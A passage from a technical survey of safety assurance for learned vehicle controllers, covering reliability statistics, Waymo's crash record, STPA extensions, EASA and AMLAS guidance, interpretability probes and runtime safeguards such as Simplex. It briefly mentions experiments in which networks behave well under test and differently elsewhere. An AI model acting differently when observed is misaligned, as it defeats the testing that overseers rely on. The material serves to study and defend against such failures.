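Here $G$ is the event that the component does its job and $s_i$ is the $i$-th situation. Engineers estimate each guarantee from a count of successes $r$ and failures $m$, which they can collect while the component runs in the car without controlling anything. With a neutral starting assumption, the estimate is $(r+1)/(r+m+2)$, and its uncertainty is $2/(r+m+2)$, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. When the situation is uncertain, the method splits each observation between the possible situations. For example, a failure when it was 80% likely to be raining adds 0.8 to the failure count for rain and 0.2 to the failure count for no rain.

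Herd and colleagues measured the recall of a network that finds objects in camera images from cars. Over the whole validation set, it found 16,101 of 24,650 people, a recall of 0.653. Recall was 0.650 in clear daytime and 0.581 on rainy nights. In fog at dawn or dusk, the network found 5 people out of 22, and the estimate fell to 0.25. The pooled figure looked precise because the set contained so many observations, but nearly all of them came from conditions other than fog at dawn or dusk.

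The fog result is stronger evidence than they suggest when they treat it mainly as a sign that more testing is needed. If the true recall in fog were 0.65, the chance of finding five or fewer people out of 22 would be below one in ten thousand, assuming the observations are independent. They may not be, since several of the 22 people could have been in the same picture.

Measuring recall separately for each condition also lets analysts calculate the effect of moving a car to a place with different weather. If a tenth of its encounters with people took place in fog at dawn or dusk and the rest in clear daylight, the same network would have an overall recall of 0.61. This cannot be calculated from a single pooled figure.

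Herd and colleagues list several limits. The number of situations multiplies with each added condition, so in a realistic operating domain most situations would have almost no data. The method counts missing a distant pedestrian the same as missing one directly ahead. It never discounts old evidence, so an estimate may be out of date if the network's performance has drifted, and it does not cover situations that nobody defined. The experiment covered only one component. In principle, the path-planning software could use the detector's guarantee as its own assumption and slow down in fog, but Herd and colleagues leave linking components in this way to future work.

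Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, adjust the confidence in a detector to current conditions while the car is driving. For an automated parking system, they use a hazard analysis to pick the conditions that matter, such as fog, lighting and speed, and a program then learns the safe limits from simulated drives. Some of these limits are odd. Under the same light and fog, one rule excludes all speeds above about 44 km/h, but another allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is not too heavy. Engineers would have to review such limits before relying on them.

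### How much failure-free running is enough

The basic calculation needs only one assumption, that each trial fails independently with the same probability $p$. The chance of $n$ trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

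Senczyszyn and colleagues' drone completed twenty runs in still air without a failure, which gives an exact upper bound of 13.9% on its failure rate, or about one failure in seven. In wind of 4.5 metres per second, where it failed once, the bound rises to about 22%.

Under this rule, a strict target requires a very large amount of testing. Airliner certification conventionally aims for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. To show this by counting failures alone, testers would need about three billion hours without one, which would take a fleet of 4,000 vehicles running day and night about 86 years.

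Road deaths are a less extreme case, because human drivers set a lower standard. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) starts from the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse, an automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death, a figure found by dividing three by the human rate. At 30 miles an hour this takes about nine million hours, roughly one three-hundredth of what the billion-hour target requires. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

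These figures are minimums because they assume that the trials are independent and resemble later use. Both are hard to guarantee. If a policy always gives the same command in the same circumstances and passes a tree once in still air, it will pass that tree every time in those conditions, so a thousand such runs amount to little more than one test.

### The largest published record

A driverless fleet has now driven about as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's figure. Waymo, Alphabet's taxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. That is about 50 million more than Waymo (2026) gave for the end of March. The company compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with police-reported crashes of human drivers, adjusted for where in each city its cars drive most.

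| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |

Human drivers would have had about 58 of the most serious crashes over that distance, and Waymo's cars had about three. The same kind of calculation as above puts the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate at 0.029 per million miles, a seventh of the human rate, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

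Waymo does not report deaths separately, because its cars have not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison in the areas where they operate. The record also excludes motorways, on which the cars have driven few miles, and none of the cities has much snow. It leaves out crashes that a Waymo car may have helped to cause without touching anyone, because police data do not count such vehicles either. The figures describe cars that can get advice from remote staff in unusual situations.

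The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, has independently checked part of the record. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of the crash reports that companies filed with the federal regulator from 2021 to 2024. The researchers discarded hundreds of duplicates and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. They counted 64 involving Waymo's driverless cars over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company, and nobody can make the argument from measured behaviour without one.

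Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports two criticisms of the comparison. The first is that Waymo's cars are new and carry costly sensors, while the average fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result mainly proves the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo's own breakdown counts against this, because emergency braking chiefly prevents rear-end collisions and the reduction was larger at junctions. Waymo's cars had 88 rear-end injury crashes against an expected 169, and 15 at junctions against an expected 404. An insurance study that Swiss Re made with Waymo also found 90% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars of model years 2018 to 2021. The second criticism, from Koopman, is that aggregate figures can work as publicity and play down unusual cases and minor incidents. This is harder to answer with more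 miles, since an individual crash may reveal a fault that the average hides.

### When the agent or its surroundings change

Waymo's 271 million miles pool all its software releases, so they cover more than one policy. Waymo defends this by arguing that smaller portions would have less statistical power and that researchers pool different manufacturers' versions of other safety technologies. Both points are fair for estimating the fleet's effect on road safety so far, but they don't settle how safe the current release is.

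Suppose a fleet drove 220 million miles, its engineers then replaced the software, and it drove another 51 million, all without a death. Let $\delta$ be the fraction of the old evidence that still applies to the new software. The upper bound on the death rate is roughly

$$\frac{3}{n_{\text{new}} + \delta\, n_{\text{old}}}$$

The same miles give a bound of 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles if $\delta$ is one, which is about the human rate, and 5.9 if $\delta$ is zero. The right value of $\delta$ depends on how similar the two releases are, and a tester who treats the software as a black box has little besides further testing to judge that by. A small change in the weights may leave behaviour almost unchanged, or it may alter behaviour in a rare situation that the new miles have not yet included.

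Waymo approves each release by testing it beforehand against acceptance criteria and setting out the reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to deploy. It uses the fleet record only afterwards, to check that process. This is a sensible reading of $\delta$, since a process that has produced many safe releases gives some reason to expect another. But it means trusting the process rather than the record, and an outsider can recount the crashes from public data much more easily than rerun the approvals. ISO's contents list for ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on retraining that includes validating and approving the system again.

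A new operating domain weakens the count in a similar way, even if nobody touches the weights. Miles driven on city streets are weak evidence of safety on motorways. Adjusting for how often each known situation occurs helps when the new place has the same situations in different proportions, as with the foggier city, but not when it has situations the old one lacked. When a service opens in a new city, the people who most need evidence from there have hardly any, as the small Austin sample in the IIHS study shows.

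### Prior evidence and the search for failures

A Bayesian analysis can shorten the test by combining new data with what engineers learned beforehand. If the earlier evidence is equivalent to $m$ failure-free miles, the distance still to drive falls to about $3/p - m$. Evidence equivalent to 200 million miles would cut Kalra and Paddock's requirement from 275 million miles to 75 million.

The credit is hard to justify because there is no agreed rate for converting a design review or a simulation into miles. The choice of rate matters most where data are scarce. When Herd and colleagues replaced a pessimistic starting assumption with an optimistic one, their estimate for the detector in fog rose from 0.22 to 0.28, while their estimate for clear daytime hardly changed.

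Testers learn more from each test when they search for failures. For example, a dangerous situation might arise once in 100,000 miles, and the car might mishandle it one time in ten. On the road, the failure would appear once in a million miles on average. If testers can stage the situation, thirty attempts have a 96% chance of exposing the failure. Waymo did something similar with real fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, replaying them in simulation with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This method is limited because the crashes came from human mistakes, and a trained network may make others that no archive of human crashes contains.

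Senczyszyn and colleagues' RL-STPA is a more systematic search that begins with a hazard analysis. Their delivery drone had to leave its package within half a metre of the target. They trained the policy on the whole mission so that it could learn strategies spanning all of it, then divided the mission into stages for testing: takeoff and open flight, avoiding obstacles, and landing. In the obstacle tests, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree with its target on the far side. Testing the stages separately makes failures much easier to trace to a stage, but it also removes the effects of earlier stages. A drone that comes out of open flight fast and tilted may reach the trees in a state that the tests never produced.

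The method calls for a grid of disturbances for each stage. The published grid includes sensor noise, obstruction of up to half the field of view, delays of up to five frames, slow or noisy motors, wind up to 40 miles an hour, fog and moving obstacles. Results are published only for wind and the arrangement of trees. Success declined in stronger wind, and in still air it fell to 90% when three trees replaced one. Most failures came from avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong. The remedy was extra training in stages, with three million time steps at each wind level, but Senczyszyn and colleagues do not report whether the retrained drone did better.

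A full search would take more than 1.5 million simulated flights for a single stage. Five levels for each of the seven disturbances that have a numerical scale, leaving out the moving obstacles, give 78,125 combinations, and each would be run twenty times. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge the amount of computation required. They also say that people have to define the stages by hand, that the simulator may differ from reality, and that the method can miss rare cases and cannot guarantee a complete list of the ways to fail. A grid finds failures only along the dimensions included in it. It would also miss a network that behaved well under test and differently elsewhere, which some experiments have produced.

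The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), written mainly for government test teams, gives the same warning in general terms. It lists black-box software and AI components, which "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios", among the chief difficulties of testing autonomous systems. It recommends extensive simulation and adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke failures. It also recommends runtime assurance, to give people some protection when the system meets an untested scenario.

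## The case for analysing the agent's internals

Searching for failures can show that an agent goes wrong in strong wind or among closely spaced trees. The right fix usually depends on why the agent went wrong, and people who want to analyse its internals think a black-box analysis doesn't explain that.

### An abort without a reason

Bowers and Thomas illustrate their point with a teaching example in which the software aborts a carrier landing because it treats sideslip at altitude as a sign of crosswind at the ship. The example does not describe an actual incident, and the slides name the X-47B only as an example of an uncrewed aircraft that works around a carrier.

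In the slides, the aircraft then aborts without warning, and the landing confirmation it sent the operator did not account for crosswind. The operator asks for another landing, and the aircraft aborts again. By the time the operator overrides the software, the fuel is lower still.

An analyst who knows only the agent's inputs and outputs can record that aborting a landing when fuel is too low is an unsafe control action. They can also propose a remedy, such as a mechanism that forces a landing once fuel drops below some level. But an agent might abort for several reasons, and that remedy doesn't suit all of them.

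| Why the agent aborts | What an engineer would change | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| It infers crosswind from sideslip at altitude | Measure the wind at the ship | Force the landing |
| It detects an object on the deck that isn't there | Improve the detection | Check the deck, then force the landing |
| It detects a real obstruction | Plan for more fuel in reserve | Keep the aircraft off the deck |

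In the last case, the fuel mechanism would land the aircraft on top of the obstruction. The operator's confusion also depends on the cause. An operator who knew that the aircraft was reacting to sideslip would see that asking again was pointless. The designers had also left out a crosswind measurement because they thought it redundant, and nobody would find that mistake by looking at the abort alone.

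Experiments can also reveal causes without analysing the agent's internals. A tester could repeat the approach in simulation, change only the sideslip, and see whether the agent still aborts. That works if the tester thinks of sideslip and the agent reacts to one input at a time. If it reacts to combinations, then with twelve inputs at five levels each, covering every pair takes 1,650 settings, and covering every group of three takes 27,500.

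The more serious difficulty is that the cause in this example is a rule somebody wrote, "if the crosswind is too high, abort", which the analyst can read. The example shows that knowing the cause is useful, but not that anyone can extract one from a neural network. Two groups have tried to extend STPA so that an analyst can at least get closer to finding the cause.

### DeepSTPA

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) begins with a survey of earlier work applying STPA to machine learning. Of 144 candidate papers, 31 combined the two. None of the 31 divided the control structure more finely than whole components, so a neural network was a single box. Only two modelled the system's development as well as its operation. Qi and colleagues regard both as gaps, because the cause of a network's failure may lie in its data, architecture or training, and engineers may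 never find it by watching the finished system operate.

DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA, keeps its steps and adds to the control structure in two ways. First, it treats developers as controllers and their decisions as control actions. For a reinforcement learning agent, the developers write the reward and the simulated scenarios, then train, evaluate and deploy the network. An analyst who finds a dangerous command at the deployment stage can follow the arrows back to the reward. Second, it gives each layer of the network its own box, which passes its output to the next.

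Qi and colleagues tried this on an automatic emergency brake that another team had trained by reinforcement learning. They describe five unsafe control actions. Developers cause two of them, by writing an incomplete reward and by choosing wrong training settings. In the third, the component does not send the correct braking signal. In the fourth, a layer filters the input so coarsely that it loses information about the scene. In the fifth, the estimated value of a command differs from its true value. The missing braking signal is easy to find with plain STPA, and they present the other four as the gain from their extension.

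The value gap comes closest to what the network has learned. The brake uses a network that estimates the value $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ of each command $a$ in situation $s$, meaning the total reward it can expect afterwards, and issues the command with the highest estimate. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the true value and $e(s,a) = \hat{Q}(s,a) - Q(s,a)$ for the error. If braking is truly better than coasting, the network still coasts when

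$$e(s,\text{coast}) - e(s,\text{brake}) > Q(s,\text{brake}) - Q(s,\text{coast})$$

Suppose braking is worth 10 and coasting 4. A network that overestimates both by 5 still brakes, but one that overestimates only coasting, by 7, coasts. So a gap between estimated and true values is dangerous only when it changes the order of the commands in a situation where the order matters, and DeepSTPA does not identify the situations in which this particular network gets the order wrong. The causes it lists are that the network generalises badly, explores too little or too much, needs too many samples, or gets rewards too rarely. These are standard difficulties of reinforcement learning with standard remedies, such as varying the training data and adding intermediate rewards, so an engineer could write the same list before the network existed.

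### UniSTPA

In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) applied the same two steps to a highway driving function in which one jointly trained system turns sensor data into steering, acceleration and braking, and the driver must take over when the car signals. They list 14 representative unsafe control actions, 11 of which occur before the car is on the road.

| Stage | Unsafe control actions listed | Example |
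|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 2 | Developers leave out scenes of vehicles weaving where ramps join and leave the highway |
| Data preparation | 3 | The map lacks some temporary speed limits in construction zones |
| Training | 4 | Training favours fast cruising over safe merging |
| Verification | 2 | The evaluator gives emergency manoeuvres too high a score |
| Deployment | 3 | The car does not ask the driver to take over after leaving its operating domain |

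Both the entries and the causes are more specific than DeepSTPA's. If the system often misses debris on the road, Kou and colleagues offer three explanations: the training data contained too few examples of debris, people labelled small objects badly, or the network's design cannot pick out small moving objects. The first two call for a dedicated set of images with its own labelling rules, and the third calls for a different network. This gives an engineer specific things to check, whereas Hobbs and colleagues named only bad training.

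Kou and colleagues also use the structure of the system while it is driving. Their system has separate modules for perception, navigation, and prediction and planning, with explicit connections between them. One monitor checks the car's motion, another the quality of perception, and a third the planned path. Depending on what they detect, the car can ask the driver to take over, reduce its performance, or switch the function off. A monitor between modules can catch a bad path before it becomes a command, which a safeguard outside the system cannot do. This doesn't work for what Kou and colleagues call a "monolithic" system, in which a single network goes straight from sensors to commands, because it has no connections between modules to monitor.

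### What the comparisons are worth

Both groups conclude that their method is more thorough than plain STPA. Neither measured this in a way that would convince a sceptic.

Qi and colleagues rated plain STPA as identifying hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as identifying them "comprehensively". They took the results for plain STPA from an earlier study of an emergency brake rather than having a second team analyse the learned one. Kou and colleagues did not run plain STPA. They say that it would have missed most of their entries, and in their comparison table they rate UniSTPA "strong" on learning-based systems and plain STPA "moderate".

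An analyst asks four questions about every control action in the diagram, so a diagram with $k$ control actions generates $4k$ questions. Adding the developers and the layers raises $k$, so the list of entries was certain to get longer whether or not the new ones mattered. DeepSTPA also takes more work. Qi and colleagues rate its time, cost and difficulty as high, against low for plain STPA.

Part of the difference also comes from where each method records causes. Plain STPA records them in step four, where an analyst could list "The developers left merging traffic out of the training scenes" as a reason why the car merges badly. The extended methods move this item to step three, which makes the plain method appear to miss something that a careful analyst might have written down one step later. The extended methods do make the item harder to forget, but that is a smaller advantage than finding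 a hazard nobody could otherwise have found.

A fair test would have two teams analyse the same system for the same number of hours, each using a different method, and then compare their lists of predicted failures with the failures that turn up in testing or service. Neither paper reports that the method predicted a failure that was later observed, or that it prevented an accident.

"Internals" here also covers both the decisions people made in building the system and its learned weights. Nearly all of the added entries concern the decisions, such as which scenes to simulate, how to label images, how much weight to give to speed, and how coarse to make a filter. Developers can document these decisions and an auditor can read them. Neither paper analyses the learned weights. Kou and colleagues write that they are "decomposing" the black box, but they divide it into smaller black boxes. An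 advocate of measured behaviour could accept most of this. Nolte and colleagues started from the car's behaviour and arrived at a requirement to label hidden areas in the training data.

The development entries matter even if no one examines the weights. Engineers can add a missing scene to the training set more cheaply than they can discover the omission on a highway, and the same omission may affect several versions of the network. This reasoning has persuaded regulators more than the comparisons have.

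### Learning assurance and AMLAS

Engineers who certify conventional aircraft software break each requirement down into smaller ones until they can trace it to particular code. This doesn't work for a neural network, because no part of the weights corresponds to a single requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore proposed "learning assurance", in which developers supply evidence about the data and the training instead. EASA describes working on the idea with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up, in a joint project on neural networks. Aviation Today (2021) quotes the agency as saying that the main challenge is to guarantee that training on samples carries over to data the network has never seen.

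The University of York's method, Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), has similar aims and is meant for any industry. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins and four colleagues, 2021) describes how developers build a safety case in six stages, from defining what the learned component is for to showing that it works on the real hardware. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024), also from York, places AMLAS under a separate process for the safety of the whole vehicle or robot. The table sets the York stages beside the questions that EASA (2026) recommended to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September and the challenges listed in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*.

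| Subject | EASA | AMLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How did the developers select, label and protect the data, and do the data represent real use? | Are the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced? |
| Training | Have the developers dealt with errors and bias that arise in development? | Does the trained model meet the safety requirements, for instance through the way the developers scored its errors? |
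| Model | Does it perform well enough, generalise, withstand disturbances and avoid unintended behaviour? | Does it pass independent tests on challenging data that its developers did not use? |
| Use | How will the operator detect falling performance or changes in the data? | Do the earlier results hold on the real hardware? |

An analyst could answer most of the questions about the model by running it, but would need the developers' records to answer those about data and training. A supplier who won't share these records can work with a worst-case analyst but would have trouble with EASA or a York assessor. Neither scheme requires anyone to explain what individual weights do. EASA does ask for explainability, meaning understandable and relevant information on how the application produces its results, in as much detail as the situation needs.

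Reinforcement learning fits both schemes poorly because developers don't collect a fixed set of examples. The agent's own commands determine what it observes next. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts the York method to this. Plans for training, testing and verification replace the datasets, and a separate team writes the verification plan. Questions about data become questions about the simulator, such as whether it reproduces real dynamics (accuracy) and covers the operating environment (completeness).

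They demonstrate this on a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal past an obstacle and eight unsafe zones. The vehicle must arrive before its energy runs out with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and keep its probability of collision to at most 0.1. All three requirements describe the behaviour of the whole vehicle. Imrie and colleagues did not translate them into requirements on the network, because nobody can label a single command as safe or unsafe when its safety depends on the sequence it belongs to. Analysts have to judge the sequence instead, so even a method that examines the development process relies on measured behaviour at this point.

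#### Why generalisation is hard to prove from the inside

The guarantee that EASA wanted in 2021, that training carries over to new data, has a simple textbook form. Let $\hat{R}$ be the network's error rate on $N$ independent training examples and $R$ its error rate in use. If the possible networks form a finite set $\mathcal{H}$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R \le \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

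A network with a million weights of 32 bits each has $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, so $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is about 22 million. With ten million training images, the square root is about 1.05. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the formula gives no guarantee.

Testing the finished network on fresh images removes the $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ term, because the test concerns one network rather than every network that training could have produced. With 10,000 fresh images and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 1.2 percentage points. Getting the same margin from the training data would take about 74 billion images. Sharper bounds exist, but the example shows why an outside test can be much stronger evidence than a theoretical argument from the training process. Both calculations assume that the images resemble those the network will see in use. Learning assurance can support that assumption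 with evidence about the data, which a test score cannot provide.

#### Where the rules stand in 2026

EASA's March 2024 guidance, Issue 02, mainly covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples labelled with correct answers. It sets some initial objectives for unsupervised learning, which uses no labels, and leaves reinforcement learning for later. EASA also limited how critical the applications could be. Aviation assurance levels run down from A, which is for parts whose failure could be catastrophic. EASA said it would at first accept nothing at level A or B for supervised learning, and only level D for unsupervised learning. A network with full control of an airliner would be well outside those limits.

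EASA's first proposed rules on AI, based on Issue 02, followed on 10 November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026 and EASA's responses were still pending in September. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026, which would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", in which a human may be absent during the operation. Comments closed on 12 August.

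Industry is working on a matching standard, ED-324, for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain AI. The responsible working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft due in December 2026. A separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning has a target date of June 2027. An applicant with a learned agent like those on the XQ-58A therefore has draft guidance, but no finished civil standard for that kind of training.

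The York method has been in use for longer. McDermid and colleagues list its use in a satellite system for detecting wildfires, medical decision support, and a pedestrian emergency brake whose safety case was written by people who had not helped develop the method. *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (Murali, April 2026) describes aligning naval camera systems with AMLAS and using STPA to find the hazards. But McDermid and colleagues admit that their approach is "not precise about the level of evidence needed". Two assessors could follow all six stages and disagree about whether the evidence was sufficient, much as they could under the car standards.

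EASA does not expect analysis of the internals to answer every safety question either. One of its four "building blocks" covers ways to limit the remaining risk, because developers may not always be able to open the AI black box. This is close to the worst-case view, with an important difference in how it treats backups. Conventional practice lets designers give a part a lower assurance level when an independent part backs it up. Issue 02 rules out such reductions inside the AI portion of a system until EASA has more experience, so adding a safeguard does not exempt the learned part from scrutiny.

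### Reading the learned weights

Interpretability research goes further than any of these schemes because it studies the computation that the weights perform. In the landing example, it would have to recover a stored estimate of crosswind and a rule that uses it, both of which are obvious in the written software.

An engineer might begin by taking the derivative of the network's abort score with respect to each input, to measure how strongly each one affects the decision to abort. A large derivative for sideslip would be a useful clue, but it would apply only to that moment in that approach, and the engineer still wouldn't know that the network is using sideslip as a proxy for crosswind.

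To look for the crosswind estimate, the engineer could run thousands of simulated landings in which the true crosswind is known and record the values $h$ that a layer produces. A "probe" is a simple formula fitted to those values, for instance

$$\hat{c} = w \cdot h + b$$

where $\hat{c}$ is the predicted crosswind and $w$ and $b$ come from the fitting. If the probe predicts well on new landings, the layer contains information about crosswind. The network may still make no use of it. The engineer can check by changing the layer's values during an approach so that the probe reads some other crosswind $c$:

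$$h' = h + (c - \hat{c})\,\frac{w}{|w|^2}$$

If the aircraft stops aborting when $c$ is low and starts again when $c$ is high, the network probably uses the estimate. In STPA terms, the probe tests for an entry in the process model, and the change to $h$ tests the decision rule. If both worked reliably, an analyst could do step four for a learned controller.

Experiments of this type have had some success with robots. Researchers have found directions inside a robot's network that correspond to moving faster or slower, and have changed the robot's speed by adjusting them. This improves on treating the network as a black box, but explaining a speed setting is much easier than explaining why an aircraft aborted one landing out of a thousand. In July 2025, Imrie and colleagues described the decisions of deep reinforcement learning policies as difficult to understand or justify, and explainable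 reinforcement learning as an active area of research.

Some recent driving systems combine camera images with language, follow spoken or written instructions, and can describe their planned movements in words. Reading these descriptions is not a substitute for investigating what caused a movement, because they are just another output. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) builds a safety case for one such system, SimLingo, which drives in a simulator. It addresses hazards from passengers' instructions, such as an order to reverse when someone is behind the car, and requires the system to reject dangerous instructions and carry out safe ones. The paper derives the safety case from driving scenarios and the system's functions, including its commentary, without examining the network. A car may report that it is slowing for a pedestrian when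 a shadow actually changed the command, and an engineer reading only the commentary could not tell. The engineer could find out by removing the pedestrian from the scene, or by the kind of intervention described above.

The limits of probes matter most for a safety case. An engineer has to choose what to look for, so a probe for crosswind will not reveal that the agent also reacts to the colour of the deck. Finding one reason for aborting doesn't rule out others, which a safety argument usually needs to do. Forcing a layer to values it never produces in flight may cause behaviour that would never occur in flight. The results apply only to one set of weights, so engineers must repeat the analysis after retraining, as they must repeat the tests.

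Engineers can still use partial results. If a probe suggests that a policy relies on sideslip, testers can concentrate on approaches where sideslip and crosswind disagree, which is a far smaller search than every combination of twelve inputs. Partial results would help more with a network that behaves well whenever people test it and differently elsewhere, as in the experiments on hidden behaviour, because ordinary test runs would never expose the difference.

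## Whether a runtime safeguard can contain any command

Analysts who assume that a network may issue any command do not need a separate argument for one that behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere. Their safety argument depends on the safeguard between the network and the vehicle. For several kinds of safeguard, engineers have proved that the vehicle stays safe whatever the network does. The proofs are sound, but they apply to a mathematical model of the vehicle, and a real vehicle may differ from its model.

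### Allowed states and safe states

A safeguard has to act before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain why by distinguishing two sets of states. Let $x$ be the state of the vehicle, meaning its position, its speed and whatever else matters, and let each safety rule $i$ be a function $\varphi_i$ that is zero or more while the vehicle keeps the rule. The allowed set is then

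$$C_A = \{x : \varphi_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every rule } i\}$$

For a car heading for a wall, the state is the gap $d$ and the speed $v$, and the allowed set is every state with $d \ge 0$. A car two feet from the wall at 100 miles an hour is in the allowed set, but no command can keep it from hitting the wall.

The safe set $C_S$ leaves out states like that one. It is a part of $C_A$ that the vehicle never has to leave, so that under a suitable controller

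$$x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_S \text{ for all } t \ge t_0$$

A car that can brake at $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 5 m/s², that is 40 m, so a gap of 45 m is safe. The rule still allows a gap of 35 m, but by then the car cannot stop in time. The safe set $C_S$ therefore depends on the brakes as well as on the rule. A limiter that clips each command to a fixed range, like those on the XQ-58A, ignores the vehicle's state, so it cannot keep the vehicle inside $C_S$.

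### Switching to a fallback

In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic ground collision system then took over, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues classify this system as Simplex, a design that switches from a controller nobody has fully verified to a simpler fallback.

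At each check, a Simplex safeguard takes the command $u_{des}$ that the agent requests, predicts the state that would follow, and sends the command $u_{act}$:

$$u_{act} = \begin{cases} u_{des} & \text{if } F(x, u_{des}) \in C_S \\ u_b(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$F$ is the model of the vehicle, which gives the next state from the present state and the command, and $u_b$ is the fallback controller. Suppose the vehicle is in $C_S$ now. If the safeguard passes the agent's command, the next state is in $C_S$ because the safeguard has just checked that. If it uses the fallback, the next state is in $C_S$ because the engineers chose $C_S$ so that the vehicle never leaves it under the fallback. The same reasoning applies at every later check. The proof does not depend on how the agent chose $u_{des}$, so it covers a neural network as well as an incapacitated pilot.

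Engineers can sometimes work out $C_S$ in advance, but this becomes intractable for complicated vehicles. The safeguard can instead simulate the fallback from the predicted state at every check. It passes the agent's command if the simulated vehicle stays in the allowed set until it reaches a condition that engineers know to be harmless, such as a car being parked or an aircraft circling in clear air. The F-16 system also simulates its recovery in flight. Longer simulations are more sensitive to noise, so it helps if the fallback reaches its harmless condition quickly.

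If the agent keeps pushing the vehicle towards the edge of the safe set, control may also pass back and forth between the agent and the fallback many times a second, which wears out the actuators. Designers can prevent this by latching the fallback, so that it keeps control until the vehicle meets a separate condition for release.

### The braking example

The agent controls the car between checks, and the safe distance has to allow for that. Suppose the safeguard checks every half-second, the car is moving at 20 m/s towards the wall, and the strongest acceleration the agent can request is 3 m/s². In the worst case the agent requests exactly that. The car covers 10.4 m before the next check and reaches 21.5 m/s, and only then does the safeguard brake:

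$$20(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(3)(0.5)^2 + \frac{21.5^2}{2 \cdot 5} \approx 10.4 + 46.2 = 56.6 \text{ m}$$

A safeguard that passes the agent's request only when the gap is at least 56.6 m contains every command the agent can send, because no command brings the car closer to the wall than full acceleration does. If the safeguard waited until the gap was 40 m to intervene, the car would hit the wall at about 13 m/s.

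If the tyres are worn and the real braking is 4 m/s², the car needs 10.4 + 57.8 = 68.2 m to stop. At a gap of 56.6 m the safeguard still passes the agent's request, and the car hits the wall at about 9.6 m/s (35 km/h) with its brakes fully on. The analysis allowed for everything the agent did, and the safeguard worked as designed. The unproved part of the safety case is now the model of the vehicle rather than the agent.

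This is usually a good trade. Engineers can measure braking strength, and because it varies with speed and load far more smoothly than a network's output may, they need fewer tests. But they still rely on measured behaviour, now the vehicle's instead of the agent's, and they have to ask whether conditions in use will resemble those in the tests.

Designers can allow for error by assuming the car brakes poorly. A rule that brakes for anything within 68.2 m would keep the car with worn tyres safe. On ice, where the car might slow at only 1 m/s², the rule would need about 240 m, and a car that braked for anything that far ahead could not get across a city. Someone therefore has to choose the worst road conditions the safeguard will cover and keep the car off roads that are worse.

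### Filtering the command

Braking at full strength is a crude response to a request that was only slightly too bold. A filter changes the agent's command as little as safety permits. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues describe it for vehicles whose motion has the form $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $\dot{x}$ is the rate at which the state changes, $f$ is the part of that change that happens without any command, and $g$ determines what a command $u$ adds. At every moment the filter solves

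$$u_{act} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \|u - u_{des}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \ge 0$$

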